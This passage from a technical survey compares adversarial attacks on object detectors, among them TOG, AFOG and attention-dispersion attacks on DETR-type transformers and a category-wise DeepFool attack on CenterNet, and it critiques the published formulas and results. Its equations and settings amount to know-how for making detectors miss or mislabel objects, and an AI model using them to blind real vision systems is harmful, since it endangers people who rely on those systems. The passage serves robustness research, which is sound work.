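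UEA is fast because it doesn't need the detector's gradient when it attacks an image. Its score is worse partly because it generates images at 300 × 300 pixels, which Chow and colleagues had to enlarge for a detector that takes 600 × 600.

TOG's larger perturbation helps it survive resizing. When the attacked images were enlarged from 600 × 600 to 800 × 800, Faster R-CNN scored 3.86% under TOG and 50.12% under RAP. Shrinking the images to 300 × 300 weakened TOG more than enlarging them did, and Faster R-CNN then scored 50.15%.

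Perturbations that TOG generated on Faster R-CNN lowered SSD300's score only from 76.11% to 75.80%, although both detectors use VGG16 as their backbone. The small drop may be partly due to SSD300's smaller input size, since shrinking the input also weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN. Still, the result shows that sharing a type of backbone is not always enough for an attack to transfer.

### One perturbation for every image

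A camera at 30 frames per second leaves 0.03 seconds per frame, far too little for ten TOG iterations. Chow and colleagues' technical report therefore includes a universal vanishing attack, which computes a single perturbation in advance. The attacker adds the current perturbation to each of 12,800 training images in turn, updates it so that more objects vanish, and clips it to stay within the same budget of 0.031. The training runs for 50 epochs.

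Computing the perturbation took eight hours for YOLOv3-M, but adding it to a new image took 0.00136 seconds. The perturbation did less damage than attacking each image separately. On VOC, YOLOv3-D kept 14.16% and SSD512 kept 46.17%, so the attack was again less effective against SSD. Chow and colleagues call this a black-box attack because the attacker doesn't need the model to use the perturbation. But computing the perturbation requires a detector's gradients, and these figures come from attacking that same detector.

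### Gradient magnitude and controlled distortion

Where TOG keeps only the sign of the gradient, Phuc, Vuong and colleagues (2024), in *Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors*, also use its size, as DAG does. Their update is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + λ · ∇ₓL(xₜ) · M(xₜ)

where L is the sum of the box, objectness and class losses, λ is a fixed step size and M is a mask built from the boxes that the detector currently predicts. Pixels outside all boxes don't move. As defined, the mask adds up the boxes, so a pixel covered by two of them moves twice as far as it would under one.

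The attack recomputes the mask at every iteration. Once the detector no longer outputs a box, the pixels that only this box covered stop changing, much as DAG drops a proposal from its active set. The attack is meant to lower each object's confidence until it falls below the detector's threshold. However, its loss is not specific to confidence, so the method is closest to TOG's untargeted attack with an added rule that ends the attack when no boxes are left.

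There is no projection. Instead, the attacker can set a limit on distortion or a desired success rate, and the run ends when it reaches either one, when no boxes remain or when the iterations run out. Phuc and colleagues define distortion as

D = 1 − NCC

where NCC is the normalised cross-correlation, the ordinary correlation between the pixel values of the original and the altered image. Brightening every pixel by the same amount leaves D at 0. For noise unrelated to the image, D depends on how strong the noise is compared with the image's own contrast. If the pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels, a distortion of 10% corresponds to noise with a standard deviation of about 29 levels. On the same image, noise within TOG's budget of 8 levels would give a distortion of less than 1%.

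Phuc and colleagues first tested the attack on YOLOv8, a more recent YOLO with five sizes from n (smallest) to x (largest). At a confidence threshold of 0.75, a distortion of 10% gave a success rate above 80%, and allowing more distortion raised the rate only slightly. Larger models needed more iterations and more distortion. For a photograph of a bear, D rose from 0.04% on YOLOv8n to 5.6% on YOLOv8x. Under the same assumptions as before, these values correspond to noise of about 2 and 21 levels. Phuc and colleagues describe their perturbations as imperceptible, but note that those for the large models are more visible.

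A lower confidence threshold makes the attack harder because the scores have to fall further. Overlapping objects also slow it down. In one image with separate objects, the detector found nothing above a threshold of 0.50 after 90 iterations. In another, where an orange lay inside a person's box, the same result took about 580 iterations.

They then attacked the five YOLOv8 models and three other detectors on COCO and PASCAL VOC. Swin-T is a detector with a transformer backbone. The table shows mAP in per cent at a confidence threshold of 0.50:

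| Detector | COCO, original | COCO, attacked | VOC, original | VOC, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n | 25.04 | 0.06 | 45.15 | 0.34 |
| YOLOv8x | 40.02 | 0.05 | 64.00 | 0.72 |
| Faster R-CNN | 27.90 | 0.10 | 46.13 | 0.09 |
| RetinaNet | 22.90 | 0.30 | 49.54 | 0.12 |
| Swin-T | 32.47 | 0.10 | 53.35 | 0.18 |

The high confidence threshold probably explains the low scores on the original images, since it discards many correct boxes before evaluation. Li and Shafto's RetinaNet, for example, scores 36.5% on COCO. Phuc and colleagues don't state how much distortion the attacks in this table used, so we can't tell from the results whether gradient magnitude is more efficient than the sign. Testing this would require running both updates on the same detector at the same distortion.

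The perturbations computed on YOLOv8x transferred best, reducing the other detectors' scores to between 1.42% and 8.57% on COCO. Phuc and colleagues attribute this to larger models producing more general noise. But attacking YOLOv8x also required the strongest noise, which alone could explain the result.

They conclude that their attack is more consistent than DAG. In their comparison, DAG reduces a one-stage detector's score from 68% to 5% but a two-stage detector's only from 70.1% to 64%. The 5% and 64% appear to be swapped, since in Wei and colleagues' experiments Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, scored 5% and SSD, a one-stage detector, scored 64%.

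## Gradient attacks on detection transformers

A transformer backbone changes little for an attacker. The Faster R-CNN with a Swin backbone that Chen and colleagues attacked still generated proposals and filtered its boxes with NMS. The detection transformer (DETR), which Carion and colleagues introduced in 2020, changes the detector's output. It has no anchors, proposals or NMS, so some earlier attacks that target these components cannot be applied to it.

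### Queries and matching

In DETR, a convolutional backbone computes a feature map. Each position on this map becomes a token, a vector that describes one part of the image. The tokens then pass through six encoder layers. In each layer, self-attention updates every token with information from all the others, giving more weight to the relevant ones.

A decoder then reads the tokens using a fixed set of object queries, 100 in the original design. Each query is a learned vector that produces one box, with a probability for every class and for "no object". On a photograph of a person, a car and a stop sign, three queries should predict an object and the other 97 "no object".

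No query belongs to a fixed place in the image, so training has to decide which query is responsible for which object. DETR does this by Hungarian matching, as Nguyen and colleagues note. The procedure computes a cost for every pair of query and object. The cost is low if the query gives the object's class a high probability and its box is close to the true one. The procedure then selects the one-to-one matching with the lowest total cost, and the loss follows from it:

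L = Σ over matched queries [ −log p(class of its object) + box error ] + w · Σ over unmatched queries [ −log p(no object) ]

The weight w is below 1 so that the many unmatched queries do not dominate the loss. If a second query also reports the car, the loss penalizes it as an error. The network therefore learns to avoid duplicates, so DETR doesn't need NMS.

PGD can increase this loss like any other, but the matching depends on the predictions, and the predictions change with the image. Suppose that two queries lie near the car and that the cost is simply the box distance minus the probability of "car":

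| Query | p(car), before | Distance | Cost | p(car), after | Distance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.60 | 0.10 | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
| 12 | 0.30 | 0.05 | −0.25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | −0.40 |

Before the step, the car is matched to query 7. Increasing the loss lowers the "car" score for query 7 and the "no object" score for query 12, which may raise query 12's "car" score. After the step, query 12 has the lower matching cost, so the car is matched to query 12 instead. The next step lowers the "car" score for query 12 and the "no object" score for query 7, which may partly undo the previous step.

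An attacker could avoid this switching by keeping the matching from the original image. But the loss would then still apply to query 7 while query 12 detects the car, much as an attack on a fixed list of proposals can miss new ones. Recomputing the matching at every step applies the loss to the query that currently fits the car best, but the loss can then switch between queries.

A vanishing attack doesn't have this problem. Its list of objects is empty, so every query has the target "no object" throughout the attack.

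### Earlier attacks on DETR

RAP can't run on DETR as published because it lowers the objectness of region proposals, which DETR doesn't have. Attacks on NMS, such as Daedalus, don't apply either, because DETR doesn't use NMS. DAG's loss could still be applied to the class scores of DETR's queries. Published comparisons report that DETR scores 28.6% mAP under DAG and 24.7% under RAP, but those perturbations were computed on a different detector and then transferred, so the scores are weak evidence of how either loss would perform with white-box access to DETR.

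PGD carries over directly. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked only the class loss, with ten steps and an L∞ limit of 10/255, or 0.039. The figures are for DETR with a ResNet50 backbone (DETR-R50) and use COCO's ten-threshold average, in per cent:

| Attack | COCO | KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.0 | 37.8 |
| FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 32.7 | 32.4 |
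| FGSM, ε = 0.05 | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| PGD, step 0.03 | 9.5 | 4.4 |
| PGD, step 0.1 | 7.0 | 3.4 |

On COCO, FGSM with the larger budget of 0.05 does far less damage than PGD. The PGD step of 0.1 is unusually coarse. If the step and the limit use the same pixel scale, each step is more than twice the limit, so it leaves every pixel value with a non-zero gradient at one end of its allowed range.

Nazeri and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for DETR. During training, DETR computes a loss on the predictions of every decoder layer, and the attack uses these intermediate losses. It starts with one gradient step on the class losses of all layers. It then runs 200 steps of Carlini and Wagner's attack, which minimises the size of the change to the image together with a classification term. Nazeri and colleagues add losses on box coordinates and overlap to this objective.

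On COCO, this left DETR-R50 with 8.4%, slightly more than PGD with the larger step. It beat PGD on a variant with a ResNet101 backbone and a finer feature map, leaving 3.4% compared with 6.3% for PGD. On KITTI, PGD was stronger against all four variants tested. Nazeri and colleagues say their attack needs much smaller perturbations than PGD, but they support this with example images, not measured norms.

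### AFOG

Yahn, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Perturbations for Large Object Detection Transformers*, presented AFOG, short for "attention-focused offensive gradient". It is PGD on the sum of the class and box losses, with one addition, a map that sets how strongly each pixel changes. The attacked image is

x′ = Π( x + A ⊙ P )

where P is the perturbation, A is the map and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. P starts as random noise within the budget and A starts at 1 everywhere. The detector's own predictions on the original image, above a confidence of 0.5, serve as the correct answer. At each iteration, P takes a signed step, as in PGD, and A takes a step along its normalised gradient. Yahn and colleagues set the map's learning rate to 0.1 after trying several values on three detectors.

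Despite its name, the map is separate from the detector's self-attention. It covers the pixels of the input image, so AFOG also works on convolutional detectors. The chain rule shows what it does. For a pixel that the projection does not clip,

∂L/∂A = P · ∂L/∂x′ and ∂L/∂P = A · ∂L/∂x′

A pixel's map value rises if its current change increases the loss and falls if the change reduces the loss. As long as A is positive, P's gradient has the same sign that PGD would use at the same image. The map therefore affects how far a pixel moves but not the direction of the step. If P is 0.02, a map value of 1.5 gives a change of 0.03, and a value of 0.5 gives 0.01. A value of 2 would give 0.04, which the projection cuts back to the budget of 0.031.

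This redistribution is mild in practice. On DETR-R50, AFOG still changed 97% of the pixels, by 0.017 on average. Yahn and colleagues compared AFOG with the same attack without the map. The map improved results by 15.1% on average and by at most 30.6%, on a detector with an InternImage backbone. If that percentage refers to the mAP left after the attack, this detector's mAP would be about 10.5% without the map, compared with 7.3% with it and 56.9% on the original images. Most of the damage thus comes from ordinary PGD on the detection loss.

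The equations in the AFOG paper add the gradient, but the pseudocode subtracts it, so anyone implementing the attack has to choose between them. Adding it fits the stated aim of increasing the loss. The pseudocode also has no step for matching queries to objects, and Yahn and colleagues do not discuss whether the matching should change during a run.

They also define a vanishing version, which works like TOG's, and a fabrication version. The latter takes all the detector's predictions, however unlikely, sets their confidence to 1 and lowers the loss against that list. They tested the three versions on twelve detectors with ten iterations each. The table shows six of them, with mAP in per cent:

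| Detector | Original | AFOG | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DETA, Swin-L | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |

DINO is a successor to DETR that works with many different backbones. The vanishing version of AFOG did more damage than the standard version on every detector except DETR-R50. This may be partly because its target never switches between queries, but that can't be the whole reason, given the DETR-R50 result.

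Standard AFOG was weakest on AlignDETR and DETA, which both use a different rule for pairing predictions with objects. DETA pairs them by IoU, as older detectors do, and brings back NMS. It has the same type and size of backbone as the Swin-L version of DINO, but it kept 25.6% while DINO kept 7.3%. The pairing rule is a plausible cause, but the two detectors differ in other ways and no experiment isolates its effect. DETA's apparent robustness disappears under the vanishing version of AFOG.

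On convolutional detectors, AFOG is about as strong as TOG. On PASCAL VOC, it reduced mAP to 2.38% on Faster R-CNN (2.64% for TOG) and 0.50% on SSD300 (0.86% for TOG), but TOG was stronger on YOLOv3. On transformers, Yahn and colleagues report that AFOG outperformed the next strongest attack on Swin-L by 82.7%. That attack transferred perturbations computed on another model, so the large margin mainly reflects AFOG's white-box access.

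Yahn and colleagues also examined attention inside DETR. Before the attack, a token on an elephant attends mostly to other tokens on the elephant. By the eighth iteration of the attack, this pattern has almost disappeared. In two examples where the attack failed, both the pattern and the detections remained.

### An attack on the encoder's attention

AFOG causes a loss of structure in the encoder as a side effect. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, August 2026) makes this the objective of its attack and uses no detection loss.

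Self-attention computes a score for every pair of tokens, based on a query vector q from one token and a key vector k from the other. (These query vectors are separate from the decoder's object queries.) If d is the length of the vectors, the score that token t gives token s is

z(t, s) = q(t) · k(s) / √d

A softmax turns the scores in each row into positive weights that add up to 1. The token then receives the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, which carry the content. Each DETR layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads.

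The attack runs in four stages:

1. Run the detector on the original image and keep the boxes with a confidence above 0.5.
2. Select all tokens that lie inside these boxes. They form the target set.
3. Choose a corrupted row of attention scores for each of these tokens in every head of the last encoder layer.
4. Use PGD to bring the actual scores as close as possible to the corrupted ones.

The main choice for the third stage is dispersion, which sets all target scores to 0. Equal scores give equal weights, so every token on the car would receive the same average over the whole image instead of information specific to its position. The loss is the mean squared difference between actual and target scores, averaged over the targeted tokens and the heads. The run starts from random noise, and each update uses PGD's signed step to reduce this loss. The target rows stay fixed during the run and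 the attack doesn't use the detector's output, so the attacker can't choose between vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling.

The choice of scores over weights matters. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022), which attacked DETR with patches, observed that the softmax often makes the gradient through the attention weights much smaller than the gradient through the value vectors, so standard attacks tend to act through the values. For example, in a row with four tokens, scores of 4, 1, 0 and −1 give weights of 0.93, 0.05, 0.02 and 0.01. With the squared loss on the scores, the gradient with respect to the first score is 2. With the same loss on the weights, and a target of 0.25 for each, it is 0.03, about 70 times smaller.

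This shrinkage is strongest in the rows where attention is most concentrated, so the rows that dispersion most needs to change have little influence on the total gradient. Uniform shrinkage wouldn't matter, because PGD uses only the gradient's sign.

### Results on eight detectors

Jayasundara and colleagues used AFOG's budget of 8/255, with steps of 2/255 and ten iterations, on the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017. Yahn and colleagues call their images the "test-dev" split but also give their number as 5,000, so the two sets are probably the same. The table compares dispersion with two versions of AFOG, using Yahn and colleagues' own figures for both. All figures are mAP in per cent, and the last six detectors are versions of DINO:

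| Detector | Original | AFOG | AFOG, vanishing | Dispersion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.97 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 0.93 |
| ResNet50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 4.18 |
| ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.98 |
| Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 4.73 |
| InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.75 |
| FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 4.12 |
| EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 11.56 |

DETR-R50's mAP under dispersion is about a quarter of its mAP under AFOG. Dispersion also beats standard AFOG on every other detector except ConvNeXt, though only narrowly on EVA, the largest, with over a billion parameters.

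Jayasundara and colleagues compare their dispersion attack only with standard AFOG. The vanishing version of AFOG, which Yahn and colleagues had already published, is stronger than dispersion on all six DINO detectors. On EVA, it leaves 4.1%, compared with 11.56% for dispersion. Dispersion therefore has a clear advantage only on the two original DETR models.

Unlike these, DINO uses deformable attention, where each token reads from a few sampled positions instead of the whole image. The token's features determine both the positions and their weights. In *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, Alam et al. (2025) exploited the positions with two patches, one of which redirects attention to the other. Jayasundara and colleagues' objective covers only the weights. Under their dispersion target, a token on a car gives its sampled positions equal weight, but those positions may still lie on or near the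 car. This could explain why dispersion works less well on DINO.

They also tried three other targets:

| Target | Change to the scores in a row | DETR-R50 | DINO, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dispersion | all equal | 0.97 | 4.73 |
| Re-ranking | order reversed | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| Peak suppression | highest score moved to the least relevant token, the rest flat | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| Permutation | shuffled at random | 2.58 | 9.22 |
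| None (random noise) | – | 39.9 | 56.2 |

Re-ranking and peak suppression beat the vanishing version of AFOG, which left 2.4% on Swin-L. But Jayasundara and colleagues tested these targets on only one DINO detector, so it is unclear whether they would also beat AFOG on the other five. Their headline result for Swin-L, 1.44%, uses the best of four targets, while the AFOG figure beside it comes from one of AFOG's three versions.

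Further tests on DETR-R50 varied the attacked layer, the budget and the number of iterations. Attacking the last encoder layer left 0.97%, and attacking all six together left 1.03%. The third layer was the least effective target, at 7.36%, and the other four left between 2.57% and 4.61%. Jayasundara and colleagues attribute the last layer's effectiveness to its direct connection to the decoder, but that doesn't explain why the first layer was a better target than the second or third. With a quarter of the budget or half the iterations, dispersion still did more damage than AFOG did at full strength.

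The perturbations also transferred somewhat better than AFOG's. Those computed on DETR-R50 reduced the ResNet50 version of DINO to 12.19%, compared with 17.81% for AFOG. The gap was less than one point for transfer from DINO to DETR-R50.

### Whether attention is the weak point

Both attacks used the same budget, step size and number of iterations, so these can't explain the gain on DETR-R50. An ablation gives better evidence that the objective matters. When Jayasundara and colleagues applied the dispersion target to the attention weights after the softmax, with everything else unchanged, the detector kept 7.96%, nearly twice as much as under AFOG. Re-ranking after the softmax left 7.45%. Targeting attention is therefore not enough to beat a detection loss, and the advantage depends on attacking the scores before the softmax.

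Jayasundara and colleagues conclude that the weakness lies in the attention structure itself, because attacks on all four targets succeeded. But the detections may instead fail because the perturbation damages the features, and the flattened attention may be only a side effect. The attacker can change attention only by changing pixels, and every change passes through the backbone first. A perturbation strong enough to flatten the scores of every token on the car must also alter the value vectors and the features from which the detector computes those scores. Random noise of the same size is a weak control for this, because it barely disturbs the features either.

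The softmax result fits both explanations. The weights in a row are equal whenever its scores are equal, whatever their value. The objective on the scores pushes them all to zero, which may disturb the query and key vectors more than flat attention requires. Measuring how flat the attention became under each objective would help to distinguish the effect of weak gradients from that of this extra disturbance.

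A more direct test would leave the image unchanged and replace the attention rows inside the network with flat ones. If DETR then still found most objects, flat attention could not be the main cause of the collapse. A second control would use the same budget to push the backbone's features away from their original values, with no attention term in the loss. Jayasundara and colleagues leave the question of how corrupted attention affects the predictions to future work.

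The case against the robustness of DETR-type detectors holds whatever the answer. For each of the twelve detectors Yahn and colleagues attacked, at least one version of AFOG reduced mAP to 5.1% or less within ten steps. Size and clean accuracy offered little protection. However, neither study attacked a transformer hardened by adversarial training or Lipschitz constraints. On SSD, Lébé and colleagues found a clear difference between two attacks only after hardening the detector. A similar test on DETR could show whether dispersion's three-point lead over AFOG grows, disappears or reverses once the detector is hardened.

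## DeepFool for a whole object category in CenterNet

*Objects as Points* (2019) introduced CenterNet, which finds the centre of each object and then estimates a width and height there. This ties every prediction to a position in the image, whereas DETR's queries have no fixed place. Like DETR, CenterNet has no anchors or proposals. Researchers call such keypoint-based detectors anchor-free.

CenterNet computes a score for every class at each position, much as a classifier does for a whole image, so DeepFool's comparison of class scores can be applied at each position. *Attacking Important Pixels for Anchor-free Detectors* (Xie, Hu and colleagues, 2023) adapts DeepFool to attack all objects of one category at once, and also presents a PGD attack on CenterNet. (Yunxu Xie, the first author, is not the Xie who led the work on DAG.) The paper extends versions from 2020 and 2021, which differ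 from it in some details of the algorithm.

### Heatmaps and peaks

CenterNet computes one heatmap per class. For an image of W × H pixels, each heatmap is a grid of W/4 × H/4 values between 0 and 1, as *From Points to Multi-Object 3D Reconstruction* (2020) describes. Xie, Hu and colleagues resized every image to 512 × 512, so each heatmap had 128 × 128 positions, and the 20 PASCAL VOC classes gave about 328,000 scores per image. Papers on this attack call these positions pixels, but "heatmap pixel" is clearer because each one corresponds to a 4 × 4 block of the image.

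A heatmap pixel is a peak if none of its eight neighbours has a higher value. CenterNet keeps the highest peaks and uses each peak's value as the confidence of its box. It builds the box from the peak's position and from a width, a height and a small position correction, which it reads from separate outputs at the peak (*Tracking Objects as Points*, 2020). This peak search replaces NMS, but it compares neighbouring scores within a heatmap instead of the overlap between boxes.

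CenterNet has a separate heatmap for each class, so the same position can be a peak for two classes. *Data Augmentation for Object Detection via Differentiable Neural Rendering* (2021) mentions this as an advantage when an object has several labels. It complicates an attack, because making "bus" the top class at a car's centre does not by itself remove the car detection. If "bus" scores 0.50 there and "car" still scores 0.45, CenterNet can report both.

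CenterNet's training loss also affects the attack. The target heatmap Y is 1 at each true centre and falls off around it as a Gaussian. At every other position, the loss multiplies the penalty for a high score by (1 − Y)⁴, which is only 0.0016 where Y is 0.8. Training therefore barely discourages high scores next to a centre, and a detected car usually has several strong heatmap pixels around its peak.

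### Runner-up pixels

CenterNet can still find objects after an attack changes the class at every heatmap pixel from which it detected them. Xie, Hu and colleagues found this when they used those pixels as the target set, the obvious choice for a category such as "car". They show two ways in which this happens.

In one example, a heatmap pixel next to the old peak becomes the new peak. Neighbouring heatmap pixels are 4 image pixels apart, so the new box is almost the same as the old one. For a person 100 pixels wide, a box shifted sideways by 4 pixels still has an IoU of 0.92 with the old box.

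In the other example, new peaks appear at the centres of a person's upper and lower halves, both still classed as "person". Xie, Hu and colleagues write that mAP barely falls in either case. The claim is less convincing for the half-person boxes, because a box covering exactly the upper half would have an IoU of only 0.5 with the box for the whole person. The new boxes must extend well past the halves to count as correct, and at most one of them can match the person.

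The paper uses the term "runner-up pixels" for heatmap pixels that can take over in this way. Almost all of them score slightly below 0.3, CenterNet's default threshold for showing a detection. The attack therefore uses a lower threshold of 0.1 and adds every heatmap pixel that scores above it to the target set of its category. On a photograph of a person, a car and a stop sign, this gives three target sets.

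DAG's 3,000 proposals serve the same purpose. CenterNet makes this easier because its heatmap pixels stay in place while the image changes. However, a heatmap pixel that starts with a score of 0.08 is in no target set, and the attack never adds it, even if its score later rises above 0.3.

Xie, Hu and colleagues also varied the threshold, using the PGD attack on VOC. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 increased the relative fall in mAP by more than 0.1, which is over 7 points for a detector that starts at 71%, so runner-up pixels clearly matter. But the attack removed about 90% of the mAP with the threshold at 0.1. If the increase was not much more than 0.1, the attack also removed most of the mAP at 0.3, and few objects would have survived almost unharmed.

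### One iteration of Category-Wise DeepFool

Let h be the category under attack and S its target set. For any class j, let Fⱼ be the sum of the scores for class j over all heatmap pixels in S. The algorithm, called Category-Wise DeepFool, repeats four steps:

1. For every class j other than h, compute Fⱼ and the gradient difference vⱼ = ∇Fⱼ − ∇Fₕ.
2. Choose the class o with the smallest value of |Fⱼ| / ‖vⱼ‖.
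3. Move the image by ( |Fₒ| / ‖vₒ‖² ) · vₒ.
4. Run the detector on the new image and remove from S the heatmap pixels that no longer count as detections of their old class.

The loop ends when S is empty. The printed algorithm has no limit on the number of iterations and no overshoot factor.

The sums in step 1 make DeepFool affordable. Handling each heatmap pixel separately would require a gradient for every class at every pixel. With sums, one gradient per class is enough, which means 20 per iteration for VOC and 80 for COCO, however many cars there are. (Read literally, the paper's notation compares only categories that the detector found in the image. That would leave no rival class for a photograph of a single dog, so the loop presumably covers all classes.)

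The disadvantage is that equal sums do not correspond to any decision the detector makes. Suppose that S has two heatmap pixels:

| Heatmap pixel | Car | Bus | Top class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | car |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | bus |
| Sum | 1.2 | 1.2 | – |

The image lies exactly on the boundary between the sums, but the detector still firmly classifies pixel 1 as a car. Step 4 therefore removes pixel 2, so that the next iteration works on pixel 1 alone. DAG narrows its active set in the same way, but it can add a removed proposal back. Category-Wise DeepFool never adds a pixel back, even if a later step restores "car" at pixel 2.

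The test in step 4 differs between versions. In the 2023 paper, a heatmap pixel stays in the set only if its top class is the same as before the step and scores above 0.1. *Category-wise Attack* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2020) describes the score test in the text, but its pseudocode checks only the class. Under the pseudocode, a pixel whose "car" score has dropped to 0.02 remains a target as long as every other class scores lower.

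Under both tests, the attack stops targeting a heatmap pixel as soon as another class outscores "car", even if CenterNet would still report the car with a score of 0.45. A stricter test would keep the pixel as a target until its "car" score was too low for CenterNet to report, whatever the other classes scored.

### A missing term in the distance

Step 2 is meant to find the nearest boundary. DeepFool's distance, as Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues and *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018) give it, has the gap between two scores in the numerator. The equivalent for a category would be

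|Fⱼ − Fₕ| / ‖vⱼ‖

but the printed algorithm has |Fⱼ| in the numerator. The score of the category under attack is missing.

A small example shows the effect. Let the target set contain four heatmap pixels on a car, each with a "car" score of 0.60, so that Fₕ is 2.40:

| Rival class | Summed score | Gap to "car" | Norm of v | DeepFool's distance | Printed distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.80 | 1.60 | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
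| Truck | 0.40 | 2.00 | 2.5 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Sheep | 0.04 | 2.36 | 2.0 | 1.18 | 0.02 |

DeepFool's formula selects "bus" and takes a step of length 0.40, which would make the two sums equal if the scores were linear. The printed formula selects "sheep", the class with the farthest boundary, and takes a step of length 0.02, which reduces the gap from 2.36 to 2.32.

In the linear approximation, the step as printed always narrows the gap between the two scores by Fₒ, the rival class's score. It therefore reaches the boundary only if Fₒ is at least half the score of the category under attack. The rule also favours classes with very low scores, because a score near zero makes the estimated distance near zero. As a result, it often selects one of the least plausible classes, so "nearest boundary" is an inaccurate description of what it finds.

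The loop can still succeed. When the "sheep" probabilities are close to zero, they barely change with the image, so ∇F for "sheep" is small and v points almost exactly in the direction that lowers the "car" scores. Each step then subtracts roughly 0.04 from the "car" sum. If the gradients stayed constant, about 50 steps would bring all four heatmap pixels from 0.60 down to 0.10, where the 2023 test removes them. Here the algorithm is closer to gradient descent on the "car" scores with very short steps than to DeepFool.

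All of this assumes that the scores are probabilities, and the printed formula would be much less harmful with logits. CenterNet converts each logit to a probability separately, so a "car" score of 0.60 corresponds to a logit of 0.41 and a "bus" score of 0.20 to a logit of −1.39. Over four heatmap pixels, the logits sum to 1.6 for "car" and −5.5 for "bus". A step based on 5.5 would cover 77% of the 7.2 gap between them. Implausible classes would have large negative sums, so they would no longer look close.

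The papers are inconsistent about whether the scores are probabilities or logits. Xie, Hu and colleagues compare the scores directly with the threshold of 0.1, which suggests probabilities. Liao and colleagues apply a softmax to the scores when they choose a category, which suggests logits, although they label the scores "logistic". Their 2020 algorithm has the same numerator, so the term was already missing before the 2023 paper. *Transferable Adversarial Examples for Anchor Free Object Detection* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) leaves Category-Wise DeepFool to a supplement and gives no formula for its step in the main paper.

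The omission could be an error in the pseudocode that is absent from the experiments. Following DeepFool requires subtracting Fₕ in the numerator. Anyone implementing the attack should also state whether the scores are logits or probabilities.

### From a dense change to a sparse one

Category-Wise DeepFool changes nearly every pixel a little. Xie, Hu and colleagues use it as the first stage of the Sparse Category-wise Attack (SCA), which tries to change as few pixels as possible.

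Finding the smallest number of pixels to change is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general. The classifier attack in *SparseFool* (2018) replaces the count with the L1 norm, the sum of all absolute changes. If the decision boundary is flat, the change with the smallest L1 norm is easy to find. SparseFool uses DeepFool to get a flat approximation of the boundary. *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers* (2022) explains that SparseFool relies on real boundaries having little curvature on average.

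SCA applies this to one category at a time:

1. Choose the category with the highest summed score over its target set.
2. Run Category-Wise DeepFool from the current image x until the target set is empty. Call the result x^B.
3. Approximate the boundary by a flat surface through x^B. Its direction w is the gradient, at x^B, of the new top classes' scores minus the old top classes' scores, summed over the target set and scaled to length 1.
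4. Go back to x and move it onto this surface by changing one pixel value at a time.
5. Run the detector and remove the beaten heatmap pixels from the target set.

Steps 2 to 5 repeat up to 20 times for a category, and the whole procedure repeats up to 50 times per image. If the attack fails on any heatmap pixels in a round, their category may be selected again, and the changes to the image accumulate.

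Step 4 is SparseFool's linear solver. It picks the image value with the largest entry in w, because that value makes the most progress per unit of change, and moves it as far as necessary. If the value reaches 0 or 255 first, the solver leaves it there and continues with the next-largest entry. (The solver's pseudocode in the 2023 paper selects from the set of values already used, which starts empty. The accompanying text shows that it should select from the rest.)

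Suppose an image has only three values, with w = (0.80, 0.50, 0.33) and a distance of 60 brightness levels to the surface. DeepFool's step would change all three values, by 48, 30 and 20 levels. The solver starts with the first value, which would have to rise by 75 levels to reach the surface on its own. If that value is at 215, it can rise by only 40, which covers 32 of the 60 levels. The second value then rises by 56 levels to cover the remaining 28. The sparse change alters two values instead of three, but its L2 length is 69 instead of 60.

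The 2023 removal test can make step 3 fail. Suppose Category-Wise DeepFool removes a heatmap pixel because its "car" score fell below 0.1, while "car" remained its top class. Its old and new top classes are then the same, so their difference is zero and the heatmap pixel adds nothing to w. If this happens to every heatmap pixel in the target set, w is zero and the surface is undefined. The class-only test in the 2020 pseudocode avoids this problem because it removes a heatmap pixel only when its top class has changed.

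### The PGD counterpart

The Dense Category-wise Attack (DCA) uses the same target sets but replaces DeepFool and the linear solver with signed gradient steps. For each category that still has targets, it computes the cross-entropy loss of the correct class, summed over the target set, and takes the gradient gⱼ with respect to the image. Each iteration then updates the image by

x ← x + (ε / 30) · sign( Σⱼ gⱼ / ‖gⱼ‖∞ )

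where ‖gⱼ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of gⱼ. Afterwards DCA removes the beaten heatmap pixels, with the same test as SCA.

Dividing each category's gradient by its largest entry prevents one category from dominating the sum. Suppose the largest entry is 0.5 for "car" and 0.01 for "stop sign", and one image value has a gradient of 0.05 for the car and −0.005 for the sign. The plain sum is positive, so the value would rise and help only the attack on the car. After the division, the entries are 0.1 and −0.5, which sum to −0.4, so the value falls. DAG adds its gradients without this correction.

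DCA takes at most 30 steps of ε/30, so the total perturbation cannot exceed ε and needs no projection. Xie, Hu and colleagues set ε to 5% of the maximum pixel value, or about 12.75 levels, which makes each step 0.43 levels. TOG's budget was about 8 levels.

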